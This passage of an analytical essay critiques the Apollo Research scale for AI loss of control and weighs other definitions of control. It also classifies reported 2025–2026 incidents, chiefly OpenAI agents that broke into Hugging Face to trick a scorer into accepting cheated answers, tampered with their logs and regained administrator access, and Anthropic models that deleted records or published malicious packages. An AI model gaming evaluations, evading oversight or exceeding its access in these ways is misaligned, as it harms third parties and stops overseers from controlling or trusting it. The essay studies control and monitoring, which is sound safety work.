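It is also odd to average the two figures, because one is the value of the people and the other is the value of what they own. If both matter, they should be added, which gives $887 trillion with 8 billion lives. If wealth matters only because people use it, the value of the lives may already include it, making the $487 trillion unnecessary.

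A more important problem is the $50,000 figure. US agencies generally use a value of $10 million or more when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They base that value on what people will give up to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

At $10 million each, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion ($80,000 trillion). This is about 147 times Stix and colleagues' figure and more than 700 years of world output. Averaging it with total wealth, as they do, would still give about $40 quadrillion. On their scale, where 100 is meant to be the maximum, $80 quadrillion scores about 115.

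The higher value also raises the cost of every event that kills people. The pandemic that Bengio and colleagues describe would cost between $20 quadrillion and $28 quadrillion, far more than the $550 trillion at the top of the scale, although Stix and colleagues class it as bounded. It would take 55 million deaths to reach $550 trillion, fewer than in the Second World War, from which humanity recovered.

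There are good reasons not to take $80 quadrillion literally. It is more than 160 times the world's total wealth, so nobody could pay it, and what people will pay to avoid a tiny risk is weak evidence of how they would value preventing everyone's certain death. But $50,000 is not a neutral alternative, because it is less than many people earn in a year and few governments would defend it as the value of a citizen's life.

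### Whether money can mark the boundary

Stix and colleagues could put the pandemic back below the top of their scale by raising the top to $80 quadrillion, but the boundary would still be in the wrong place for some events. An event that killed 99 percent of humanity would cost $79.2 quadrillion, only 1 percent less than extinction, and the two would be about 0.03 points apart on their scale. But 80 million people would survive and might rebuild. If existential catastrophe means losing humanity's long-term potential, the difference between these two events could matter more than anything else on the chart.

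The price leaves this out because it covers only the people who die, or at most a few billion more, and not all the people who might have lived later if humanity had survived. Including them could make the price almost any number, because it would require estimating how many there would be and deciding whether their lives count as much as those of people alive now.

A dollar figure therefore can't mark the upper boundary. Permanent disempowerment could cost nothing, while a war from which humanity recovers could cost more than the dollar value Stix and colleagues put on extinction. The definition would be clearer if it left out dollars and depended on whether people could still eventually recover and decide their own future.

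### Judging an event while it unfolds

That question is hard to answer before an event is over. In Critch and Russell's story, the characters struggle to tell when the production web becomes harmful. The change is so gradual that people have difficulty organising against it, and eventually it is irreversible. An official applying the Apollo scale in the early years would have found no loss of control. Later, the official would have found a costly problem that people could still contain, and would have called it bounded. These judgments would have been the same whether shutdown or extinction followed.

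In *AI 2027* there is even less warning. The day before the chemical spray, almost everyone is infected but nobody has died of it. The measured harm is zero, so the event doesn't yet qualify even as a deviation. Most people are dead within hours of the spray, and the event never looks bounded at any stage.

Carlsmith argues that such judgements could become less reliable as AI systems improve, because a more capable system can better predict which misbehaviour people would detect. There may then be fewer visible incidents even if the system's goals are no better. Training can add to the problem, since a system penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that people would discover.

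He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't spread on purpose. If radiation readings fall after an accident, there is probably less contamination. If an AI system with the goal of staying in operation shows no activity after engineers have deleted the copies they could find, they may have removed it, or it may be hiding.

People can also overestimate how serious an event is. Someone classifying the 2010 flash crash before share prices recovered could easily have thought it far worse than it was.

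For these reasons, an official should estimate the chance that an event will become permanent instead of choosing only the most likely degree. If the production web had a 90 percent chance of ending in recovery, "bounded" would be the best single label, but the 10 percent chance of no recovery would matter more to the decision.

The dollar value assigned to extinction determines how high the risk must be to justify a shutdown. Suppose that shutting down the production web would cost $16.7 trillion and remove the risk of extinction. If extinction is valued at $543.5 trillion, the shutdown would be worth its cost if the risk were above about 3 percent. At $80 quadrillion, the threshold would be about 0.02 percent. If the losses from the shutdown lasted twenty years instead of one, these thresholds would rise to about 61 percent and 0.4 percent.

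## Measuring lost control instead of harm

The main conceptual objection to the Apollo scale is that its three degrees rank events by damage, which can differ greatly from how much control people have lost. Persistence is closer to control than severity is, because it concerns how hard a system is to stop. But Stix and colleagues estimated both from the same dollar losses, so an event that costs almost nothing scores almost nothing on both axes, even if nobody can stop the system behind it.

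### Four cases

Suppose a capable AI agent has copied itself to servers that its developer can't find. It holds working passwords to several banks but hasn't used them. Nobody can shut it down, and it has done no damage. None of the three degrees fits, because a deviation has to be easy to stop and the other two involve great harm. Stix and colleagues use the term "suspended loss of control" for a loss that is going to occur but hasn't yet produced its outcome. That term doesn't clearly fit either, because nobody knows whether the agent will ever use the passwords.

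Great harm can also happen while control over the AI system is intact. For example, a company might store $5 billion worth of microchips in warehouses that an operator thinks are empty. The operator tells an AI system to test the sprinklers. The system obeys and stops as soon as he tells it to, but a minute of water has ruined the chips. The loss scores about 66 on the Apollo scale, slightly more than the scenario in which an AI system steals billions and empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it.

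Stix and colleagues could reply that the sprinkler accident isn't loss of control, since the system was neither misaligned nor faulty. That seems right, but it means that anyone using the scale must first judge whether people lost control, and the scale doesn't help with that judgement.

The third case is a small program on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers keep and no single owner can edit. The program publishes a line of verse once an hour and can do nothing else, but nobody can remove it while the blockchain runs. Ranking systems by harm gives the sensible result that no government needs to worry about this program. A scale that measured only whether people can stop a system would absurdly rank it with the hidden agent.

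The last case illustrates passive loss of control on a small scale. A city council uses an AI system to draft its budget, and the system never disobeys. In the first year, the councillors argue over every page. By the tenth year, they approve the draft in a few minutes, and the officials who could have written a different one have retired. The budgets are good, so there is no harm to measure. The councillors could still vote the draft down, but they would have nothing to put in its place.

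Three of these cases have involved no harm so far, but they call for very different responses. Someone should search for the hidden agent, the verses need no action, and the council should probably hire a budget officer.

### Why officials might rank by harm anyway

Officials have to set priorities, and it is reasonable to set them by consequences. A ministry with ten investigators can't look into every AI system that ignores an instruction. It also has to compare the risks from AI with those from floods and epidemics, and it can estimate the harm from all three, but there is no obvious way to measure how much control people lose in a flood.

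Losses of control are also extremely common if every case counts. Chin and colleagues, who want to measure control directly, give missed trains, damaged goods and lost elections as everyday examples. An agency that started from their concept would need a way to pick out the cases that matter, and the obvious way is by their likely harm.

This is a good defence of caring about harm, but the harm an event has done so far is only part of its consequences. Suppose a faulty system cost $2 billion before engineers switched it off permanently, while the hidden agent has cost nothing so far. If the agent has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, its expected cost is $10 billion, and an official who cares only about consequences should deal with it first. Ranking by future harm therefore depends on measuring control, because estimating that 1 percent requires knowing what the agent can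 reach and how likely anyone is to stop it.

### Control as setting and getting goals

Chin and colleagues define control in terms of people's goals rather than AI systems' behavior. They consider people in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. Winning the lottery doesn't count, because nobody can do it reliably without cheating. Making the sun rise doesn't count either, because it will rise whatever anyone does.

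Control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs their plans, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Finally, the smaller goals that people or machines pursue on their behalf must serve the larger ones.

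The capacity requirement is the least familiar of these. A thermostat may measure the temperature perfectly and turn the heating on at the right time, but the room will still go cold in a blizzard if the boiler is too small, or if the owner has limited a big enough boiler to half power to save fuel. Chin and colleagues call what a system could do its intrinsic variety and what it will do its effective variety. Whether the room stays warm depends on the effective variety.

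They apply this to Klarna, a payments company that introduced an AI assistant for customer service. The company reported that the assistant did the work of 700 agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. It resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for a person. Klarna sharply slowed its hiring. Service then got much worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff. The company had lost some of its capacity to deal with hard cases, and with it some control over the quality of its service, even though the assistant hadn't escaped, deceived anyone or resisted a command.

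Under this definition, a fairly weak AI system can therefore cause a loss of control without gaining any control itself. For example, a flood of AI-generated fake evidence may leave courts unable to decide cases properly, even though no AI system is running the courts.

The definition also allows for partial losses, because people can lose control of one goal and keep control of another. Chin and colleagues use the *Titanic* as an example. If the iceberg had ruptured only four of the ship's watertight compartments, the crew would have lost control of those four but could probably have sailed on to New York. It ruptured five and they lost the ship, but with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably still have reached New York. Similarly, a company that can't control one of its AI agents may still control its bank accounts, and a country whose banks are in chaos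 may still control its power grid.

This describes partial loss better than a dollar figure does, but it doesn't produce a ranking. Chin and colleagues give no weights for comparing ten small lost goals with one large one, just as the definition of severity gives none for comparing many inconveniences with one death. They also let the people who set a goal decide what counts as plausible and reliable.

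A more awkward consequence is that people can stay in control by wanting less. The councillors have lost control if they want to choose how the city spends its money, but they have perfect control if all they now want is an approved budget before the end of March. Chin and colleagues count it as a failure when people replace a good goal with a worse one. But someone then has to decide which goals are worse, and the councillors may sincerely prefer free evenings to deciding how the money is spent.

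### One control loop and where it can break

Safety engineers have a narrower method. Barrett and colleagues adapt STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and its hazard-finding technique, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Engineers in safety-critical industries have used both for decades. In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control, which can happen even when no component breaks. People have lost control of a system once it operates outside its safety constraints.

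For example, an online shop lets an AI agent pay refunds. The safety constraint is that the agent must not pay out more than $10,000 an hour without approval. An engineer watches a log of the payments and has a switch that cuts the agent off from the shop's account. The control loop looks like this:

```
              ENGINEER (controller)
               |              ^
  cut-off switch              payment log
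     (actuator)|              |(sensor)
               v              |
        REFUND SYSTEM WITH AI AGENT
            (controlled process)
```

The loop can fail at any of these points, including the engineer's own decisions. Her rules about when to act, which STPA calls the control algorithm, can be inadequate, or her understanding of how the agent behaves, which STPA calls the process model, can be wrong.

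| Part of the loop | How it can break |
|---|---|
| The engineer's rules | The shop never set a limit, or dropped it after a quiet year. Or she knows she should cut the agent off but won't, because the shop can no longer handle refunds without it. |
| The engineer's picture of the agent | She thinks the agent pays valid claims, but it has learned to pay whoever complains the longest. |
| The switch | The command arrives late, or the agent tricks the login system into treating her as an impostor. |
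| The agent | It receives the command and ignores it, because obeying would interfere with its goal. |
| The log | Payments are missing from it, or the agent has altered it. |

STPA also distinguishes four ways an order can be unsafe. The engineer may fail to cut the agent off when it is overpaying, or cut it off when it is working properly and leave customers without their money. She may act too late, or for the wrong length of time, for example by reconnecting the agent before anyone has found the fault. Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to avoid with AI, because an agent can act much faster than the person in charge of it.

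Barrett and colleagues also include disobedience for a good reason among the ways control can fail. Suppose the engineer accidentally orders the agent to refund every customer twice, and it refuses. The agent has stayed within its safety constraints, and it would be odd to call its refusal an accident. Including the refusal is still defensible, because an agent that overrules her mistaken orders may also overrule correct ones.

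Unlike measuring dollar losses, this method lets an engineer find a fault before it costs anything. Nancy Leveson, who developed STAMP, observed that control systems often degrade as organisations become complacent. Weaknesses accumulate until some event triggers an accident, and investigators then tend to fix the trigger and leave the organisation as it was. If someone at the shop had disconnected the cut-off switch six months ago, an audit would find this even if every refund since then had been correct and there was nothing to record on the Apollo scale.

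However, the method does not measure how much control people have lost. Its results also depend on the choice of constraints. If the shop sets its limit at $10 million an hour, it will probably never lose control by this definition, even if it goes bankrupt. Barrett and colleagues analysed only one simple type of loop in detail, in which a person controls a system that contains an AI. They left out interacting agents, AI systems that modify themselves and systems with no single controller. The last omission matters most for gradual loss of control.

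### A deadline for intervention

The operational standard that Eurasia Review published in October 2026 adds a time limit to the loop, since people have control only if they can intervene before it is too late. To respond, they must detect the problem, decide what to do, deliver the intervention and confirm that it worked.

Suppose these steps take the shop's engineer four, three, one and two minutes, so her full response takes ten. If the agent could empty the account in six minutes, she doesn't have control over it in any useful sense, even though her log and switch both work. A faster switch would hardly help, since delivery takes only one of the ten minutes. The shop would need a payment limit that takes effect without her and that the agent can't change.

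The article distinguishes three findings that are easy to confuse. If a system exceeded its authority, there was a boundary violation. If people couldn't contain it in time, control failed. If the evidence is missing or unreliable, control is unverified. The third is the easiest to mishandle, since an organisation may carry on just because it can't prove that anything is wrong. For important missions, the article proposes that the organisation should have to show that it can still enforce its limits on the system, and should reduce what the system may do if it can't.

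This seems the most practical of the three approaches, though its results depend heavily on what counts as "authorised". An organisation that authorises its agents to do almost anything will record very few violations. The three approaches would apply to the four cases as follows.

| Case | Setting and getting goals | Control structure | Intervention in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden agent with bank passwords | Lost, for the goal of shutting it down | Lost, if shutdown must always be possible | Failed, because nobody could contain it |
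| Sprinkler accident | Lost by the company, though not to the AI | Lost, through a wrong order | Intact, because the operator authorised the test |
| Program that publishes verse | Intact for almost everyone | Intact, because there is no loss to prevent | Intact, because its actions have no consequences |
| Council that always approves the draft | Depends on what the councillors want | Degraded | Intact, because the council authorises every budget |

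The approaches differ on the sprinklers because they concern control over different things. The operator controlled the AI system perfectly but not what happened to the chips. An AI regulator would probably want control over the system, while the owner of the chips would care more about control over what happens to them.

### How pilots define an upset

Aviation shows how an industry can measure a dangerous state separately from its consequences. *Aircraft Loss of Control* (Belcastro, Newman and colleagues, 2016) describes loss of control as a leading cause of fatal accidents in every class of transport aircraft. It can result from many hazards, often in combination, and the paper analyses it as a problem of dynamics and control.

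Pilots also use the related term "upset", which has a numerical definition. Ransbury and Kochan (2011), in *Pilot Project*, quote this definition from an airline industry training guide. An aircraft is in an upset if it unintentionally pitches more than 25 degrees nose up or more than 10 degrees nose down, or banks more than 45 degrees. Flying at a speed inappropriate for the conditions also counts as an upset, even within those angles.

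An airliner can be in an upset without anyone getting hurt. For example, it may roll to 50 degrees by accident before the pilot levels the wings a few seconds later. Flying into a mountain with the wings level and at a normal speed is not an upset, although everyone on board may die.

The angles are based on normal operations, since the definition covers whatever pilots don't ordinarily experience in airline flying or training. Ransbury and Kochan estimate that most commercial pilots spend more than 99 percent of their careers within these limits of pitch and bank, which cover less than 5 percent of the attitudes an aircraft can be in. Pilots therefore have little practice flying an aircraft in an upset. The risk of a fatal accident rises the further the aircraft goes outside the familiar range and the longer it stays there, so the definition is useful even though most of it doesn't refer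 directly to danger.

An upset isn't the same as loss of control, which can come before an upset or result from one, according to Ransbury and Kochan. The industry thus has a precise definition of something easy to measure and closely related to the loss of control it worries about. AI researchers could do the same without first agreeing on what control is.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Pitch and bank angle mean much the same on any airliner, but no similar quantity is common to an agent that pays refunds and one that writes software. Even in aviation, the speed part of the definition requires judgement, because the right speed depends on the conditions. An AI system might also use information about where the limits are to hide that it has crossed them, which an aircraft can't do.

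### What to measure in AI systems

The closest equivalents for AI are probably the time it takes to detect an unauthorised action, the time it takes to stop the system, and the share of its copies that people can stop.

The time to detect should start at the first unauthorised action, which investigators may discover only later. The UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation in July 2026 and, according to Eurasia Review, terminated the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That hour is the time to stop, and it doesn't show how long the agents had been acting without authorisation before anyone noticed.

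The time to stop should run until someone has confirmed that every part of the system has stopped, including any tasks it passed to other programs. Averaging these times can mislead. If nine shutdown drills take 10 seconds each and the tenth takes 20 minutes, the average is a little over two minutes. An operator with a five-minute deadline might accept that average, although one drill missed the deadline by 15 minutes. The article in Eurasia Review recommends against letting an average hide the slow cases, and recommends testing again whenever the system gets a new model, tool or permission.

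The share of copies that people can stop means little unless one also knows how fast the remaining copies can multiply. Suppose there are *N* copies, engineers stop a share *s* of them every hour, and each survivor turns into *k* copies by the end of the hour. The number of copies after an hour is then

*N* × (1 − *s*) × *k*

The number of copies falls only if *s*, the fraction that engineers stop each hour, is greater than 1 − 1/*k*, where *k* is the factor by which the survivors multiply in that hour. Engineers have to stop more than half of the copies each hour if the survivors double, and more than 90 percent if they multiply tenfold. If engineers stop 80 percent of 1,000 copies, there will be 400 an hour later in the first case and 2,000 in the second.

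Such a threshold would be more informative than a fixed percentage, because it separates outbreaks that shrink from those that grow. Chin and colleagues suggest much the same distinction for loss of control in general. They argue that some failures are inevitable, so what matters is whether a failure dies down or gets worse.

Measuring *s* is difficult because the number of existing copies may be unknown. A company could hold a drill in which one team hides 50 harmless copies on its network and another team looks for them. If the searchers find 45, they can find 90 percent of copies that aren't trying to hide. They would presumably find a smaller share if the system were trying to hide its copies. The other measurements have a similar problem, since a system that can tell when it is in a drill might stop promptly in every drill but ignore the command in a real emergency.

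None of these three numbers would detect a problem at the city council, where the AI system would stop at once if told to. One could measure how often the councillors change the system's draft, but if they never change it, they may have stopped reading it or the draft may be good. A better test would be to put a few errors into a practice draft, such as funding for a bridge that the city has already built, and count how many the councillors catch. The council could also write one department's budget without the system and see how long it takes.

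### Gradual disempowerment

The council is a small version of the hardest case for any definition based on events. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI capabilities never jump suddenly and no AI systems conspire to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve people as well as they do largely because they depend on people. Companies need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output, and about 60 percent of output goes to paying for labour. People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think this matters less than the dependence, which is easy to overlook because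 nobody has ever seen a society without it.

If AI systems can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, the dependence on human work ends. Companies that keep close human supervision lose out to companies that don't. Young people have less reason to train for jobs that AI systems may soon do, and as fewer people can do these jobs, a switch to AI becomes more likely. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to listen to its citizens. Citizens could try to protect their position through politics, but the companies that gain from automation can use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

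Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be as rich as before or richer, because they own shares or receive payments from the state, but they decide less and less of what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Economic growth could hide the first outcome for a long time and might continue through the second.

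It is hard to find an event in this process. Each company has good reasons to automate, each decision is authorised, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner wants. An engineer could switch off any of these systems within seconds. The time to detect, the time to stop and the share of copies would all look excellent even though people are losing influence over the process as a whole, because these measures only cover control over particular systems.

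Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study, so their scale doesn't cover a form of loss of control that many researchers take seriously. Adding a fourth degree wouldn't solve this, because there is nothing to assign a degree to.

Some gradual losses of control end in an event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, describes a catastrophe that follows a build-up of smaller disruptions. An official could classify that catastrophe on the Apollo scale, but she would be like Leveson's investigators, who fix whatever set off an accident and miss the years of decline that made it possible.

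A better approach might be to track trends, such as labour's share of income or the share of government revenue that comes from taxing wages. If labour's share fell from 60 percent to 40 percent in ten years, that would be a reason to worry, but it wouldn't prove that people had lost control. People who work little could still be in charge if they vote and own shares in the machines. There is also no record of normal operation for setting a threshold, as there is for aircraft.

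The argument itself may be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls while companies still need many human workers, much of the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues describe would remain. Voters might also act in time. Even if companies use their wealth to resist, as some reply, reform would be difficult but could still succeed.

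Of the alternatives, only the definition of control as setting and getting goals clearly covers gradual disempowerment. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that humanity as a whole has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. But it has sometimes behaved as though it had such a loop. Scientists found that certain chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the ozone layer began to recover. One could ask whether people in any future economy could still do this. If AI-run companies depended on a chemical that was harming people, then to be in control, people would have to be able to discover the harm, agree on a ban and make the companies comply. This would be true even if the companies' AI systems had never disobeyed an order.

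## How the incidents of 2025 and 2026 would be classed

In November 2025, Apollo Research inferred that "loss of control" does not cover "AI-related events occurring today", because none of those events had done damage on the scale of its 12 scenarios. Over the following year, AI agents broke into the systems of several companies. The inference still holds if incidents are judged by harm, since no known incident has cost close to $1.4 billion. It is harder to defend if they are judged by persistence, because OpenAI needed more than one attempt to end the largest incident, in July 2026.

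### The incidents of 2025

The two 2025 cases that Apollo Research discusses are clearly deviations. People could immediately stop the coding assistant that deleted a database, and OpenAI's Operator spent only $31.43 on eggs.

In December 2025, a coding agent caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services. The outage would have had to cost about $108 million an hour to reach the $1.4 billion line, and only a failure of a large part of the cloud could plausibly cost that much. The same month, according to Hindustan Times, researchers working with ROME, an agentic model from the Chinese company Alibaba, noted that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open unauthorised connections to outside machines. The direct loss was presumably some computing time.

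### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it ran them in an environment meant to keep them off the public internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product.

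According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents reached the internet on July 8. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between July 11 and 13, they used these to enter the company's production systems, where they ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* puts the total at about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026).

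The best evidence about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. Forlini (2026) summarises their findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on a board they had improvised from a file-sharing system, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

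OpenAI had started these agents for its own tests; they were not copies that a runaway system had made of itself. The attack grew because more of the agents on the board joined in.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task by cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Early accounts, such as The Decoder's, instead describe the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. The agents also tampered with the logs of their own actions. This behaviour rules out a simple misunderstanding, which was still a possible explanation for the deleted database.

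The intrusion lasted less than three days, but it was part of a longer series of events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents in a shared software service |
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test |
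| July 5 | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | Cyber testing resumes |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
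| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and begins to contain them |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same model family |

### Severity

Neither company has published an estimate of what the incident cost. According to Shivam, Hugging Face says that the only customer content the agents accessed was the ExploitGym solutions, which were in five datasets. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data.

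The main costs were therefore probably investigation and repair. If 200 people worked on these for two months at $25,000 a month each, the total would be $10 million, which scores about 47 on the Apollo scale. An estimate ten times higher would score 54. The threshold is 62, which corresponds to $1.4 billion, or 140 times the first estimate. By severity, this is a deviation, well below the threshold.

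The threshold also suits this case better than most because it comes from a minimum for cyberattacks on data. This incident was such an attack, although no person ordered it.

It is harder to decide whether to count the research OpenAI lost when it stopped work on the research model and other models derived from it, and moved the affected versions into restricted storage. Apollo Research included the cost of a shutdown in its estimate for the production web, so consistency would require counting OpenAI's loss too. But counting it would make an event look more severe because the company responded cautiously. If OpenAI had permanently discarded models that cost $1.5 billion to develop, the intrusion would have been classed as a bounded loss of control, while a company that kept using the same models would have had only a deviation.

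The estimate also leaves out what could have happened. Many developers build on files they download from Hugging Face, and agents with production credentials might have been able to tamper with some of those files. Forlini raises the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or a hospital.

The intrusion resembles the first half of a bounded scenario in which an AI system hacks into other computers and steals billions of dollars. OpenAI's agents also ran their own code on other organisations' machines and tried to hide what they were doing. No real event has yet matched the damage in Apollo Research's scenarios, but some of the steps leading to that damage have now happened.

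### Persistence

OpenAI found it harder to prevent further harmful actions than the dollar estimate suggests. On July 5 and 6 it revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found, but on July 8 agents got out through a different one. On July 19, agents running on another internal model used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access.

OpenAI was running all the agents, so it could easily stop any one of them. But new agents could read the messages of earlier ones and use their tools and stolen credentials, so the problem continued after a test ended. Whether the event was persistent depends on what counts as the AI system. If each agent is a separate system, there were hundreds of brief events. If the agents and their shared files count as one system, that system stayed active for weeks. The Apollo scale has no rule for choosing between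 these interpretations.

Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion itself, and its investigators did so without knowing who was behind it. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. For several days, Hugging Face couldn't switch off the agents, and OpenAI, which could, didn't know about the attack. The Record adds that Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work.

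The time to detection depends on the starting point. Eight days passed between the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems on July 11 and the alert on July 19, which concerned something else. Counting from the June 27 alert, OpenAI took 23 days to begin the containment that worked. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. The June alert shows a different weakness, though, because responders had found the message board and traced the activity to the ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff still advised letting it run. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication at the time.

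Once OpenAI understood the situation, it acted quickly. In the first hours of July 20, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then had to rebuild a computing cluster, a database and storage systems. The last known version of the model family kept running until July 29, six days after staff had reported that the family was shut down.

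By the deadline test that Eurasia Review published, control had failed for the Hugging Face operation. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single compromised machine to administrator access across several of the company's clusters, and the response did not begin until eight days later.

A deviation is simple to stop at little or no cost, and the intrusion was neither simple nor especially cheap to stop. It also fell well short of CyberChain Reaction, in which people have to take hospitals and ports offline. Judged by persistence, it seems to belong near the lower edge of bounded loss of control. Apollo Research's single dollar estimate would not capture this persistence and would place the event at about 47 on both axes. If harm and persistence were measured separately, the event would show limited harm but considerable difficulty in stopping it, a combination missing from Apollo's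 chart.

### The intrusion under the official definitions

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers the intrusion on several grounds, because the agents broke their operators' rules, went beyond the scope of the test and tampered with the records of their actions. Read literally, the EU and UN definitions also cover it, because OpenAI failed to direct or constrain the agents. However, the known harm probably falls short of the significant effect on the EU market that the Code requires for a systemic risk.

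RAND's definition fits this incident better than it fit the deleted database. Human oversight failed to constrain the agents, and the result could reasonably be called "potentially catastrophic" because they held production credentials at a company that many developers rely on.

Under the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, control is lost only if there is no clear path to regaining it. On July 12, Hugging Face could see how to keep the agents out but not how to stop them. OpenAI could have stopped them, though it didn't yet know it needed to, so these two definitions probably exclude the case. The Gladstone definition excludes it more clearly, because the agents did not escape all human efforts to contain them.

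### What Russell is measuring

Stuart Russell said in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. His reason was more specific than the break-in at Hugging Face, as Hindustan Times quotes him saying that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". In his account, agents escaped, broke into Hugging Face, and then returned and took over a large part of OpenAI.

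OpenAI's report supports much of this. Agents gained administrator control of a cluster in the company's research environment. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The details are less precise. OpenAI describes the activity against its own systems as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face, and some of that activity began on July 9, before the break-in. "A large part of OpenAI" also seems too strong, since the report describes activity in the research environment and no effect on products.

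Russell measures who had effective authority over the machines. On July 19, agents had powers over a research cluster that only OpenAI's administrators should have had, which is a significant loss of control whether or not it did much harm. The Apollo scale measures the resulting harm, which was mostly the work of cleaning up. If the agents had taken over the same cluster and done nothing with it, Russell's description would still apply, but the event would score even lower on the Apollo scale.

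He added that such events "could easily occur in financial markets". This claim is about what the same failure could do elsewhere, so a scale of past harm can't confirm or refute it. OpenAI similarly called the incident a "warning shot" (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*). On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the independent investigators calls it a major warning shot.

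The incident's rating on the scale therefore doesn't refute Russell. Someone who disagrees with him would have to show that the agents had less authority than he thinks or that OpenAI could have taken that authority back sooner, and neither follows from the incident having done little damage.

### Other tests that reached real systems

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 on a cyber evaluation in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to win approval for it, but a human maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm.

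Unlike most incident reports, this one includes the number of runs in which nothing of the kind happened. Such actions occurred in about 8 percent of runs. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from 5 to 14 percent, and the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use with the safeguards on. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute recorded, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. This doesn't show that Mythos 5 is more prone to such behaviour unless both models had a similar number of runs.

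Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026, all from evaluations in which people had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. An early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on another organisation's system after its attempts to abort had failed. Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before it backed off. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.

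In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents worked around a barrier between them and the internet, whereas Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had an open connection that its testers didn't know about, and it attacked what may have looked like its assigned target. If the model was following its instructions, the loss of control was mostly the testers' mistake, as in the example of the sprinklers and the microchips. The difference would matter little to the business that lost its records, but it would change the remedy.

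On October 9, Anthropic described further unintended actions by its models, summarised in Eurasia Review. One model submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and another worked around restrictions to reach protected data. Anthropic said the impact was minimal. But several of the cases happened during regular use of agents, not in tests, so removing a faulty internet connection from the test environment wouldn't have prevented them.

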